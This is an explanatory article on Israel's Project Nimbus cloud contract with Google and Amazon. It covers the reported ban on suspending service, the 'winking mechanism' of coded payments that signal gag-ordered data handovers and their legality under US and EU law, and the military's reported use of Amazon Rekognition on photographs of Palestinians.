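# Project Nimbus: the reported contract terms and the "winking mechanism"

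## What is Project Nimbus, and what did the 2025 reports rest on?

Project Nimbus is the Israeli government's contract with Google and Amazon for cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI) services. Cloud computing means renting storage, processing power and software in a company's data centres instead of running one's own machines. Israel signed the contract in May 2021, and the users include the military, the security services and civilian ministries. Press reports usually put its value at $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported, based on leaked Israeli documents, that Google and Amazon had accepted two unusual terms, one about cutting off service and the other about foreign demands for data.

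### What Israel bought, and for whom

Israel's Government Procurement Administration, a Finance Ministry body, leads the project, which began in early 2019 according to the administration's *Nimbus Tender*. The Defense Ministry and the military are among its partners. The project has five parts: rental of services from the two companies, a government policy on cloud use, help with moving existing systems to the cloud, cost control, and a digital marketplace where ministries can buy other firms' software that runs on the two companies' clouds.

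Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, won the tender in April 2021 against Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* (Scheer, 2021) reported the signing a month later and described the customers as Israel's public sector and military. In return, the companies committed to purchases and industrial cooperation in Israel worth 20% of the contract.

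Israel wanted its data stored in the country. Communications Today reported that officials planned six data centres there and would use centres in Ireland, the Netherlands and Frankfurt until those were ready. *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done* (Orbach, 2021) gave 2023 as the date for the switch to local centres. In that interview, Boaz Maoz, Google Cloud's director for Israel, said that Google builds three centres wherever it sets up a local cloud and that Israel had demanded the same number.

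Google announced in *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* (Daniels, 2021) that the contract covered "all government entities" and that universities, health maintenance organisations and municipalities could join. The announcement gave healthcare, transportation and education as examples and did not mention the military. But The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* drew on two confidential company reports in which Google staff listed the Defense Ministry and the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence service) among the customers. Nimbus was to carry their unclassified work, and a second contract, code-named "Natrolite", would cover classified work. Google did not answer The Intercept's question about its part in Natrolite.

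State-owned companies use Nimbus too. The Intercept confirmed two more customers, the weapons maker Israel Aerospace Industries and the Israel Land Authority, which distributes land in places including the occupied West Bank. The big arms manufacturers are required to use Nimbus, according to *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* (Biddle, 2024).

The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* drew on files prepared for Google's executives to describe the company's services for these customers, which ranged from videoconferencing software to large-scale data analysis and AI tools that detect objects in images and video. Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) relayed later Guardian documents showing that the Israeli army moved 3.5 million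 photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by facial recognition.

### The money and the duration

The $1.2 billion figure seems to go back to a sum of 4 billion shekels, which NDTV reported in April 2021 as the initial investment in local cloud sites and Communications Today gave as a minimum for the six data centres. Later coverage treats the same figure as the value of the whole contract, shared between the two companies. That is hard to reconcile with the files The New York Times reviewed, in which Google forecast $1.26 billion over seven years for Google alone.

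In that forecast, Google expected an estimated $525 million from the Defense Ministry between 2021 and 2028, about 42% of its Nimbus revenue, and $208 million from the rest of central government. The remaining half a billion dollars or so would come from other customers, such as local governments and some health care providers. These were forecasts, and the war in Gaza that began in October 2023 may well have changed what the army buys. Google's papers also included a much larger estimate of $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, but The Intercept reported that figure as the possible revenue from an Israeli data centre that would also serve banks and private companies.

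The contract initially runs for seven years, and Israel may extend it to as many as 23 years in total, until 2044. Google disclosed these terms in its 2021 announcement. In an internal report, its staff wrote that the company would have "limited ability" to walk away. Israel, by contrast, could add other suppliers or stop working with the current ones after the first seven years, officials said in 2021.

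### The two reported terms

A cloud company's terms of service are its standard contract with customers, and its acceptable use policy lists the uses it prohibits. Google Cloud's terms, as quoted in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), prohibit uses that "violate, or encourage the violation of, the legal rights of others", along with anything that can cause death or serious harm.

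A request for proposals (RFP) is the document in which a government states its requirements to bidders before anyone signs a contract. The final contract may keep, soften or drop those requirements, so an RFP is only weak evidence of the terms the government obtained. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described Nimbus as "an RFP" from Israel's Finance Ministry, in an interview that KQED quoted. A gag order is a legal order that forbids a company from telling a customer that an authority has demanded or received the customer's data.

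According to the October 2025 reports, the contract bars Google and Amazon from revoking or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaches their terms of service. If a company has handed Israeli data to a foreign authority and a gag order prevents it from telling Israel, the contract reportedly also requires it to alert Israel through a coded payment. This arrangement became known as the "winking mechanism", and the contract reportedly labels it "special compensation".

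### The leaked papers

Abraham (2025), in *‘No Restrictions’ and a Secret ‘Wink’*, gave +972's account on 29 October 2025. The Guardian published its own article the same day, and Local Call was the third partner in the investigation. It was the Guardian that obtained the papers, which came from Israel's Finance Ministry and include a finalised version of the contract. The reporters also spoke to people familiar with the negotiations, none of whom they named. In the text of +972's article that The Wire republished, the main claims have these sources:

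| Claim | Stated basis |
|---|---|
| Israel may move to the cloud, or create there, "any content data they wish" | Contract terms that the Guardian saw |
| The companies must make the coded payment within 24 hours of handing over data | The contract, with the Guardian's explanation of the code |
| Israel may use any service unless it breaks Israeli law, infringes copyright or resells the technology | A Finance Ministry analysis of the deal |
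| The companies agreed to "subordinate" their own terms of service to the contract | A government memo from several months after the signing |
| Israel's demands "might collide" with US law | Israeli officials' remarks in the leaked documents |
| There can be "no restrictions" on the kind of data Israel stores | One unnamed person familiar with the drafting |
| Officials feared that the companies might restrict or end service | Documents, together with unnamed people who knew of internal discussions |
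| The army has made extensive use of infrastructure set up through Nimbus | Several unnamed Israeli security sources |
| Israel planned to move a surveillance archive from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's | Unnamed intelligence sources who spoke to the Guardian |

The reporting on the two disputed terms therefore rests on documents, while the unnamed sources matter most for how Israel has used the cloud since. The finalised contract is the strongest evidence because it records what the parties agreed, not just what Israel asked for. The analysis and the memo are weaker because Israeli officials wrote both, and officials can misread a contract in their government's favour or overstate a success to colleagues. The memo does describe a concession that the companies had already made, which makes it somewhat more credible.

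Only the Guardian is reported to have obtained the papers, and other outlets worked from its account. The Israeli business daily Globes, for example, attributed its story to documents "seen by" the Guardian. More coverage therefore does not mean that more people have checked the contract. The Guardian article also quotes only phrases and parts of sentences from the papers, so readers cannot tell whether a neighbouring clause narrows the suspension ban or adds a condition to the payments.

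Google's internal reports offer a partial check on the reported terms, since they come from a separate leak and from the other side of the deal. According to The Intercept, staff wrote that Google must "Reject, Appeal, and Resist Foreign Government Access Requests", and must consult Israel before answering law enforcement requests, in some cases getting its approval. They foresaw that this could make the company breach foreign legal orders. These reports are good support for the claim that Israel bargained for protection against foreign investigators. However, neither The Intercept nor The New York Times reported finding the payment code in Google's files, and one detail in the files is evidence against the reported terms on Google's right to suspend customers.

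### Why Israeli officials wanted such terms

According to the article in The Wire, one of the officials' worries was that a court in a country where Google or Amazon operates would order the company to give Israel's data to police, prosecutors or security agencies, perhaps for an investigation into abuses against Palestinians. Keeping the data in Israel would not remove that risk, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American law enforcement compel US cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. During the first years, the plan was to serve Israel from data centres in the European Union, where local authorities would have had more direct power over the machines.

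A gag order made the problem worse for Israel, because the government might never learn that it had lost control of the data. This explains the odd design of the winking mechanism. Its coded payments let Israel know that a disclosure has taken place and, in most cases, which country was behind it, but they cannot prevent the disclosure.

The suspension ban addressed different fears. The article in The Wire explained that due diligence laws in the European Union can require a company to look for human rights abuses anywhere in its supply chain and to deal with those it finds. A company that fails to do this may be taken to court. Israeli officials thought that activists and human rights organisations could use these laws to sue Google and Amazon and push them to end their business with Israel. They also thought the companies might end it themselves under pressure from employees or shareholders.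 In one leaked document, they described the danger as a supplier deciding that "a certain customer is causing them damage" and no longer selling to it.

In 2018 Google workers protested against Project Maven, an agreement to help the Pentagon identify people in drone videos, and the company ended the work the next year when the contract expired. The reports don't make clear whether Israeli officials had this precedent in mind, but the officials discussed the general concern openly. The Times of Israel's *Amazon Web Services to open data centers in Israel in 2023* cited Finance Ministry officials who said the agreements would ensure continuity of service even if the companies came under pressure to boycott the country. By July 2021 Google employees had petitioned against the deal, and Maoz told Orbach that their opinions would not affect how Google ran its business. The motive for the suspension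 ban was therefore public four years before the leak, whereas the winking mechanism has no similar public record from 2021.

When officials drafted the contract, they thought legal challenges abroad were unlikely. The fear of a cut-off has looked more reasonable since September 2025, when Microsoft revoked the Israeli military's access to some of its products. Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender and served Israel under separate contracts. Shortly before that decision, the same three outlets had revealed that Israel was storing a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, in breach of the company's terms of service.

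### Whether the contract is public

The Israeli government has posted a 63-page overview of the contract on its public contracting portal. The Intercept found in it that a special document, the Adjusted Terms of Service, replaces the companies' standard terms for Nimbus. When the outlet asked for that document in 2024, the Finance Ministry refused because it was "confidential". In October 2025, the ministry again told the reporters that it would not disclose "private commercial terms". As of early December 2026, no full text of the final contract appears to be public, so the wording of the suspension ban and the payment clause is available only in the fragments that journalists have quoted.

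## Can Google or Amazon suspend Israeli government or military users?

Google and Amazon probably cannot suspend Israeli government or military users without breaking the contract. According to leaked Finance Ministry documents, the companies are not allowed to cut off or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel violates their terms of service or they adopt new policies that forbid what it is doing. A company that tried would face legal action for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties, The Wire reported. The size of the penalties is not public.

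Google and Amazon run the data centres and the software, so they could presumably still lock an account despite this suspension ban. But Israel would then have a claim against them, and the penalties would be expensive.

### What Israel still may not do

The Finance Ministry's analysis of the deal lists three limits: Israel may not use the services to break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. The last two protect the companies' business. Only the first could protect the people whose data Israel stores and analyses, and only as far as Israeli law does. The contract therefore seems to allow surveillance that is legal in Israel, even if it breaks another country's law or a company's own rules.

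Google's staff described almost the same rule in a January 2021 report, three months before the company won the tender. They wrote that customers could use the services "for any reason except violation of applicable law", according to The Intercept. This supports the ministry's analysis. "Applicable law" is arguably wider than Israeli law, since Israel also has obligations under international treaties. However, the staff also noted in the report that Nimbus would be under Israel's exclusive legal jurisdiction, so an Israeli court or an arbitrator would probably decide whether Israel had broken any law.

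It is also unclear what the companies could do if Israel crossed one of these limits. The contract might let them suspend the user responsible, or it might only let them complain or claim damages.

### Evidence from before the leak

A suspension ban had been mentioned before 2025. In 2021, soon after the tender, reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether Google could ever cut off service to the government. He said the tender requirements ruled this out, as The Intercept later recounted. He was describing the requirements for bidders, so his answer alone does not prove that the final contract kept the ban.

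*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) described the term more fully, linking to a Times of Israel article about the 2021 signing. By this account, the companies can neither shut down their services in Israel nor deny them to particular government entities. The second restriction probably matters more in practice, because a company that wanted to stop some misuse would more likely block one army unit than disconnect the whole Israeli state, including its health and education ministries. A ban on total shutdowns alone would still let the company block that unit.

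In 2024, The Intercept reported on the 63-page overview of the contract. According to the overview, Israel adjusted the companies' service agreements for each service they supply, and these Adjusted Terms of Service are "the only terms that shall apply" to what Israel uses on their clouds. The government may also "make any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue. The overview is good evidence because Israel published it, but it mainly shows which terms apply and includes little of their content. The Adjusted Terms could in theory repeat many of Google's usual prohibitions, and nobody outside the deal can check.

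A separate document covers the project's digital marketplace for other firms' software. It bars any restriction on the services offered there, "including 'permitted use' rules", and lets government clients move any type of system or information to those services, even vital and highly sensitive ones. An acceptable use policy is a set of permitted use rules, so Israel evidently chose to exclude such policies from at least one part of Nimbus. The document doesn't establish which rules apply to Google's and Amazon's own storage or AI tools.

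The same article quoted a December 2020 email in which Edward du Boulay, a Google lawyer, warned company executives that if Google won, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" that Israel could change unilaterally. He also warned that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages if Israel breached any rules on permitted uses.

Google also faced a practical problem, according to internal reports that The Intercept described in a later article. The January 2021 report predicted that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, and that it could not restrict the types of services or information that the Defense Ministry and Shin Bet moved to the cloud. A second report, written after Google had won the contract, said that if Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, which staff called "extensive and often ambiguous",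 the reading most favourable to the customer would prevail.

Both reports also described a "Classified Team" of Israeli Google employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of the company. The team might therefore learn about a sensitive use of Google's cloud without the knowledge of the managers who enforce the company's policies.

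León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, reviewed portions of the files. The Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* summarises his finding that Google has limited ability to monitor Israel's use, mitigate harm or interrupt its services. His review makes it less likely that the journalists misread the files, but it isn't independent evidence about the final contract because he read the same papers.

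Google's human rights consultants, Business for Social Responsibility, had recommended withholding AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers. They also recommended including Google's AI principles in the contract, which at the time ruled out using its AI for weapons or surveillance. The New York Times reported that Google had withheld such tools in other countries but not in Israel, and that Israel did not add the principles to the contract.

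### The finding that Google could suspend customers

In the same December 2024 article, The New York Times reported from Google's files that Israel had told the company that Google had the right to suspend customers who violated its terms of service and acceptable use policy. This appears to contradict a contract that does not allow suspension for breaching the terms of service.

Both reports could be true in at least three ways, but these are inferences because nobody has published the clauses side by side.

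The simplest explanation is timing. The New York Times placed Israel's concession in negotiations that followed the consultants' advice of early 2021. Israel might have accepted a right to suspend at that stage and removed it before the signing in May, or changed it afterwards using the power du Boulay described to alter the contract. In that case, the 2025 reports would describe the terms that apply, because they relied on a finalised version of the contract. One weakness is that, in The Intercept's account, Israel did agree to abide by the acceptable use policy, and Google still cites that policy as binding.

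It is also possible that the two reports refer to different terms. If "terms of service" in Google's papers meant the Adjusted Terms, Google could suspend a customer only for breaking rules that Israel had already rewritten. That right would cover few of the uses that worry Google's critics.

Finally, Google may have read its acceptable use policy narrowly. The second internal report, as The Intercept described it, treated the policy mainly as a tool against illegal content such as sexual imagery and computer viruses, although the policy's ban on violating other people's legal rights seems broad enough to cover abusive surveillance. Google's staff saw a "relatively low risk" of a violation because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". Letting Google suspend a ministry employee who spreads a virus would barely affect Israel, so officials could have granted that right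 while refusing any control over military use.

Different or narrow rules would make suspension rare, but they wouldn't fully remove the contradiction, because the leaked contract reportedly bans suspension even when Israel breaks the companies' terms. The most plausible explanation is that Google's policies apply to Israel, but the contract overrides them wherever the two conflict. That would fit both the government memo saying the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms and the rule that conflicts are resolved in the customer's favour. Israel could then have promised to follow the policy without giving Google any effective way to enforce it.

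All of this evidence concerns Google. No comparable internal files have emerged from Amazon, so the claim that Amazon accepted the ban relies more on the Israeli documents.

### Why Microsoft could act

In September 2025, Microsoft acted against the Israeli military over the military's archive of intercepted phone calls. This is the closest thing to a test of what a cloud company can do when its contract has no such clause. The Jerusalem Post identified the user as Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, and wrote that Microsoft had "canceled" its cloud and AI agreement with the unit. +972 described a narrower step, the loss of access to some products. In both accounts, Microsoft continued to serve Israel, including its army.

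The Israeli newspaper attributed the difference between the Microsoft case and Nimbus to the type of contract. Military intelligence and the Defense Ministry had bought from Microsoft directly, outside the Nimbus tender and on standard commercial terms, so the company could easily end the arrangement on its own. The disputed data was also on a server outside Israel, which the paper blamed on negligence. Nimbus, by contrast, keeps most data on servers in Israel, has an arbitration system for disputes between the state and the companies, and imposes heavy sanctions on a company that withdraws unilaterally.

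The paper didn't make clear where it got these details, although the sanctions match the penalties in the leaked documents. The sanctions seem to be the most important of the three differences, since they directly raise the cost of a cut-off. A company could probably still disable an account from abroad with the servers in Israel, but Israeli courts would have power over the equipment and might order the company to keep the service running. Arbitration could help either party, since it gives Israel a quick way to get a ruling and lets Google or Amazon argue that a suspension was justified.

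Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they accepted Israel's conditions. If so, losing the contract in 2021 helped leave Microsoft free to act in 2025. This explanation is plausible given du Boulay's warning that the terms were not negotiable, but Microsoft's bid is not public, and price or technical quality may have mattered more.

The ban also protected only part of the army's computing when the story broke. The Jerusalem Post reported in October 2025 that the military was far from having moved to Nimbus and still relied largely on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper considered Nimbus much safer than the Microsoft contract, but it said most of the AI work under Nimbus still took place abroad. It also said Israel remained exposed to arbitrary decisions by foreign companies because it had no "sovereign cloud", meaning data centres under its own control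 that could also run critical AI systems.

Cutting off a military user can also have a limited effect if another supplier will take the work. Israel reportedly planned to move the phone calls from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's, where the ban on suspensions would better protect Israel's access to them.

### The photographs on Amazon's cloud

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian published an investigation by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham into a military project on Amazon's cloud. According to leaked documents and military sources, the army uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. It wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, an Amazon AI image-analysis service that can recognise faces.

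Rolling Stone, a department of the army's software unit, handled the upload. It is named after a database the army has used for many years to collect information on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to Perspektif, the database contains identity and family details, property records, work permits, checkpoint crossings and judicial records. Because Israel controls the population registry in both territories, its databases also hold millions of photographs taken for the identity documents Palestinians receive at 16.

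After the ground invasion of Gaza in October 2023, soldiers also photographed displaced people as they passed through temporary checkpoints, and the army compared these pictures with its databases. It isn't known how many of the 3.5 million photographs came from the checkpoints.

The upload appears to have been part of a larger data transfer. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* reported that Israel had moved sensitive intelligence and military data to Amazon under Project Nimbus. This is the most detailed public evidence so far that military intelligence has used the Nimbus clouds for more than office work such as email or payroll.

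How far the army used the results is less certain. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* relayed a report that the military used Rekognition early in the war to identify hostages and suspected militants. But BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a very short summary of coverage in the Israeli daily Haaretz, reported that it was unclear whether the system ever became operational. Both could be right if the army ran small experiments and then planned a much larger project that it may not have finished.

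Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an AI incident register entry based on a single press article, noted that the documents don't show what accuracy thresholds or human checks the army applied. The documents also don't link Rekognition to any specific arrest or detention. This matters for enforcement because Amazon's acceptable use policy forbids activities that cause "serious harm" to people, and a wrongful detention would be much easier to judge under that rule than the storage of photographs.

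*Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the military told Amazon it was uploading the images for facial recognition with Rekognition. This is the most important detail for the suspension ban because it means Amazon reportedly knew the purpose. Amazon told the Guardian that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. Both accounts can be true, since a company can know what a customer intends to do without being able to watch it happen. But if the documents are accurate, Amazon had enough information in early 2024 to ask whether the project complied with its policies.

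It is not known whether Amazon asked. It may have concluded that its rules allowed the project or that the contract left it no power to object, or it may never have reviewed the question. No suspension, warning or penalty under Nimbus has come to light at Amazon or Google. This lack of known action is consistent with the suspension ban, but also with a company choosing to keep a large customer it had the right to suspend.

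## How would the coded payments work, and would they break secrecy orders?

Under the reported winking mechanism, Israel would learn from the size of a payment which country had secretly received its data. Making such a payment would probably break a typical US gag order, but signing a contract to make these payments probably did not.

### From the demand to the payment

The process starts when a foreign court, prosecutor or police force orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and a gag order forbids the company to tell Israel. The company gives the authority the data and then pays the Israeli government within 24 hours. According to Globes, the money goes to the Finance Ministry.

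The payment is a four-digit sum in shekels, made up of the country's international dialling code followed by zeros:

| Country that received the data | Dialling code | Payment in shekels |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +1 | 1,000 |
| Italy | +39 | 3,900 |
| Ireland | +353 | 3,530 |
| Netherlands | +31 | 3,100 |
| Germany | +49 | 4,900 |
| Uzbekistan | +998 | 9,980 |

The American, Italian and Irish sums appeared in press reports, and the other three follow from the same rule. Dawn's *Israel demanded Google, Amazon use secret code to bypass legal obligations* (2025) reported that payments would range from 1,000 to 9,999 shekels. In practice the highest payment would be 9,980 shekels, since Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* identified Uzbekistan's dialling code as the highest in use.

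If the company thinks a gag order bars it from even signaling which country is involved, it must pay 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000. At the same exchange rate, the payment that signals the United States is about $300. These sums are trivial for Google and Amazon, so the "special compensation" hardly compensates Israel for anything and is valuable for the information it conveys.

### What Israel would learn

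The code works because no country's dialling code begins with another country's code. If +35 and +350 both existed, each would produce a payment of 3,500 shekels and Israel could not tell them apart. Codes that end in zero are also unambiguous. Only Greece's +30 produces a payment of 3,000 shekels, because no country uses +3 or +300.

Some countries share a dialling code, however. The United States, Canada and much of the Caribbean use +1, while Russia and Kazakhstan use +7. Israel would presumably take a payment of 1,000 shekels to mean the United States, where both companies are based, but it could not be certain. International courts have no dialling code. If the International Criminal Court in The Hague wanted Israeli data, it would probably need a national authority to enforce the demand, and the payment would then indicate that country rather than the court.

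The sum also doesn't reveal which agency asked for the data, what it received or why. The warning comes too late to stop the handover, but Israel could still use it to complain to the other government, move related files that investigators had not yet requested, or warn officials whose names appear in the data. Investigators seek gag orders to prevent this kind of reaction.

### Would a payment break a US gag order?

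The CLOUD Act's rule on data stored abroad (18 U.S.C. § 2713) covers everything in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", so it would reach Israeli data stored near Tel Aviv. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) stressed that the act changed neither the standards nor the process for compelling data. Prosecutors therefore still generally need a warrant to get the contents of stored communications.

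With a warrant, the government does not have to notify the customer. The company normally may do so, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explained in *D.C. Circuit Limits Scope of Non-Disclosure Orders Under the Stored Communications Act* (2025), unless a court forbids it. Section 2705(b) of the U.S. Code lets a court order a provider "not to notify any other person" that a warrant, subpoena or court order exists. The court must have reason to believe that notice would lead to one of five harms:

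- danger to someone's life or physical safety
- flight from prosecution
- destruction of evidence or tampering with it
- intimidation of potential witnesses
- other serious harm to an investigation, or undue delay of a trial

The section doesn't limit the ban to any particular form of notice, such as letters or emails. Israel would learn of the demand just as well from a bank transfer whose meaning both sides had agreed in advance. A company would seem to have a weak defence if it argued that it had only paid money and never mentioned a warrant, because the contract gives the payment a single meaning, which is that the company has handed over data and may not say so.

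The 100,000-shekel payment has the same problem. It hides the country, but Israel would still learn that a secret demand had succeeded somewhere, and a section 2705(b) order bars the company from revealing that the demand exists. This fallback would help only if an unusual order let the company admit a handover but not name the country.

Some technology companies have used a "warrant canary", a regular public statement that they have received no secret orders, which they stop publishing once they receive one. The legal theory is that a court can order a company to keep quiet more easily than it can force the company to publish something false. The coded payment is harder to defend on this theory because the company has to make a payment after the order arrives.

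In July 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a judge, not the investigators, must find reason to expect that disclosure would cause one of the harms listed in the law before a gag order can apply. The social media company X had challenged an order that let prosecutors, for a year, attach a gag to any subpoena they issued in an investigation. The ruling may reduce the number of gag orders, but a company that receives a valid one still has to obey it.

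The FBI can also demand some records without first going to a judge by sending a national security letter. Under the U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, these letters cover details such as a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the contents of files. A senior FBI official can impose secrecy by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or a person's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company then may not tell "any person" that the FBI has sought or obtained the records, except people it needs in order to comply, its lawyers, and anyone the FBI approves.

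If the company told one of its accountants why to send Israel 1,000 shekels, the accountant would not fit any of these exceptions, so the company might break the rule before Israel received the money. However, the rule specifically forbids disclosing the FBI's involvement, and the sum doesn't name the FBI. That gives the company a slightly better technical defence than it would have against a court's gag order, although Israel could easily guess who had asked. It is also unclear whether the contract requires a payment when the company hands over billing records.

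### The exception for some foreign governments

US law, in section 2703(h)(5) of the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, lets a provider tell certain foreign governments about a demand covered by a secrecy order. The foreign government must have a CLOUD Act agreement in force with the United States, and that government's laws must give providers similar rights to challenge and disclose demands. The provider may tell only the body that the agreement designates, and only about a demand for the contents of communications belonging to one of that country's nationals or residents.

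Israel does not appear to have such an agreement. In March 2026 Daskal counted only two, with the United Kingdom and Australia, and described talks with the European Union and Canada as stalled. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the British agreement began in 2022 and the Australian one in 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* page has entries for all four partners but not for Israel. Google and Amazon therefore could not have relied on the exception when they signed the Nimbus contract, and they probably still can't.

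An agreement would not fully solve the problem, because the exception lifts gag orders under section 2705 but not the secrecy requirements of national security letters. The exception's phrase "national or resident" also fits a private person's emails better than a ministry's own files.

The exception does suggest that gag orders cover foreign governments, since Congress would otherwise have had little reason to write an exception for some of them in 2018. That helps to answer a possible argument for the coded payments, that a foreign state is not a "person" and so falls outside the ban on notifying "any other person".

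A company without the exception can still ask the court to change or cancel the gag order, and section 2703(h) explicitly preserves that right. But the company has to stay silent unless the court agrees, whereas the winking mechanism doesn't involve the court.

### European orders

Outside the United States, whether a coded payment would break a secrecy order depends on the law of the country that demanded the data. The European Union's main new instrument is the e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, according to eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published*. It lets authorities in one member state send an order for data directly to a provider's establishment or legal representative in another. The provider usually has 10 days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency.

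The regulation, as reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, requires a company that stores data for a customer to tell the customer about the handover. The authority can ask the company not to tell the customer for as long as necessary to avoid obstructing the criminal case. The company must also take technical and operational measures to keep the order confidential. A coded payment would seem to break these rules if the authority had asked the company not to tell the customer.

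However, the regulation probably doesn't cover most of the Israeli government's data. When a provider stores data for a public authority, only the state where that authority is located may issue an order for the data. Israeli ministries are outside the EU, so no EU prosecutor could use the regulation to obtain their files. State-owned companies such as Israel Aerospace Industries may be less protected, because a court might not treat an arms manufacturer as a public authority.

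European investigators have other routes, including powers under national law and requests for legal assistance between governments, each with its own secrecy rules. These were the routes Israeli officials had to plan for in 2021, two years before the EU adopted the regulation.

### The duties to consult and resist

The coded payment looks like a fallback for when resistance to a foreign request has failed and a gag order rules out an open warning to Israel. In internal reports leaked to The Intercept, Google's staff described duties to resist such requests and consult Israel about them. Google also had to notify Israel as early as possible if Nimbus came under legal scrutiny abroad. These steps would all come before any data left the cloud, while Israel could still influence the outcome.

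Consulting Israel about a demand covered by a gag order would be even harder to defend than the payment. Google would have to reveal the demand to ask for Israel's view, so Israel would learn of it before investigators received the data. The drafters may have meant the payment to replace consultation in such cases, but the published fragments don't show whether they did.

The duty to resist is easier to reconcile with the law, as long as resisting means going to court. Under section 2703, a provider can ask a US court to cancel or narrow some orders if they cover an unusually large amount of data or would be too burdensome. The CLOUD Act also lets a provider object that an order conflicts with foreign law, but again only if the foreign government has an agreement with the United States. For Israel, Google would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges weigh the interests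 of other countries. If the court rejects its arguments and any appeals fail, the company has to comply.

Other contracts handle gag orders lawfully. *A Practical Guide to Challenging Gag Orders* (2021), by the US law firm Alston & Bird, describes the EU's standard clauses for companies that send personal data abroad. If a gag order stops a US company from giving notice of a demand, the clauses require it to use its "best efforts to obtain a waiver", so that it can share as much information as possible as soon as possible, and to keep a record of those efforts. This protects the customer less than the Nimbus terms do, because a judge can refuse the waiver and the customer then hears nothing, but it lets the company comply with both its contract and the court order.

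### What lawyers and Israeli officials thought

The legal experts the Guardian consulted disagreed. Some, including several former US prosecutors, called the arrangement highly unusual and thought the coded messages could violate a company's duty to keep a subpoena secret, The Wire reported. A former US government lawyer called it "awfully cute" and doubted that a court would be sympathetic. Several others considered it a "clever" workaround that might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit.

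The more critical view seems better supported for ordinary US gag orders, because section 2705(b) is worded broadly. The letter-of-the-law view is more plausible where a secrecy rule is narrower, as with national security letters, or where a foreign statute bans only certain kinds of disclosure. The experts' reasoning isn't public in any detail, and no court is known to have ruled on a payment like this.

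Israeli officials noted in the leaked documents that if their demands conflicted with US law, the companies would have to choose between "violating the contract or violating their legal obligations". This remark is strong evidence that the officials knew of the legal risk, since they had no obvious reason to invent a weakness in their own deal. They may have meant all their demands, including consultation, and not only the payments. The remark also suggests that the contract has no general exception for cases where foreign law forbids what Israel wants, because such an exception would have spared the companies that choice.

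### Signing the clause and using it

A gag order applies to a particular demand, and a company can break it only after receiving it. Google and Amazon didn't disclose any existing warrant to Israel by signing the contract in 2021, so the signing alone probably didn't violate section 2705(b) or the rules on national security letters. A prosecutor might still try to treat the clause as an agreement to obstruct future investigations, but that case would be hard to bring without an investigation that the companies had harmed.

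A company that used the code by paying 1,000 shekels after receiving a US gag order could be punished for contempt of court, and the contract would help prosecutors prove what the payment meant. The risk has grown since the code became public in October 2025, because any investigator who obtained the companies' payment records could look for matching sums.

No such payment has become public, and neither company answered when the reporters asked whether it had used the code. A company could obey the gag order and not pay. This would breach the contract, but Israel would have trouble finding out, because the gag order would hide the handover that should have triggered the payment.

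## What do Google, Amazon and Israel deny?

Google, Amazon and Israel's Finance Ministry deny that anyone broke the law. None of them has specifically denied that the Nimbus contract contains the suspension ban or the coded payments, although Google called the accusations against it false.

### Google

Google sent the same statement to several outlets on 29 October 2025. Engadget and Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025) both printed it in full. A spokesperson said that "the accusations in this reporting are false" and that it was absurd to imply the company had been involved in illegal activity. Google didn't specify which accusations were false. The reporters had alleged that Google signed two unusual clauses and that one of them could lead it to break the law. Most of Google's statement was about the law.

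The spokesperson called the idea that Google would evade its legal obligations, in the United States or elsewhere, "categorically wrong". This denial is about Google's conduct and leaves open what the contract requires. It would be true if the contract had no payment clause, and it could also be true if Google signed the clause but planned to obey any gag order, or if its lawyers considered the payments legal.

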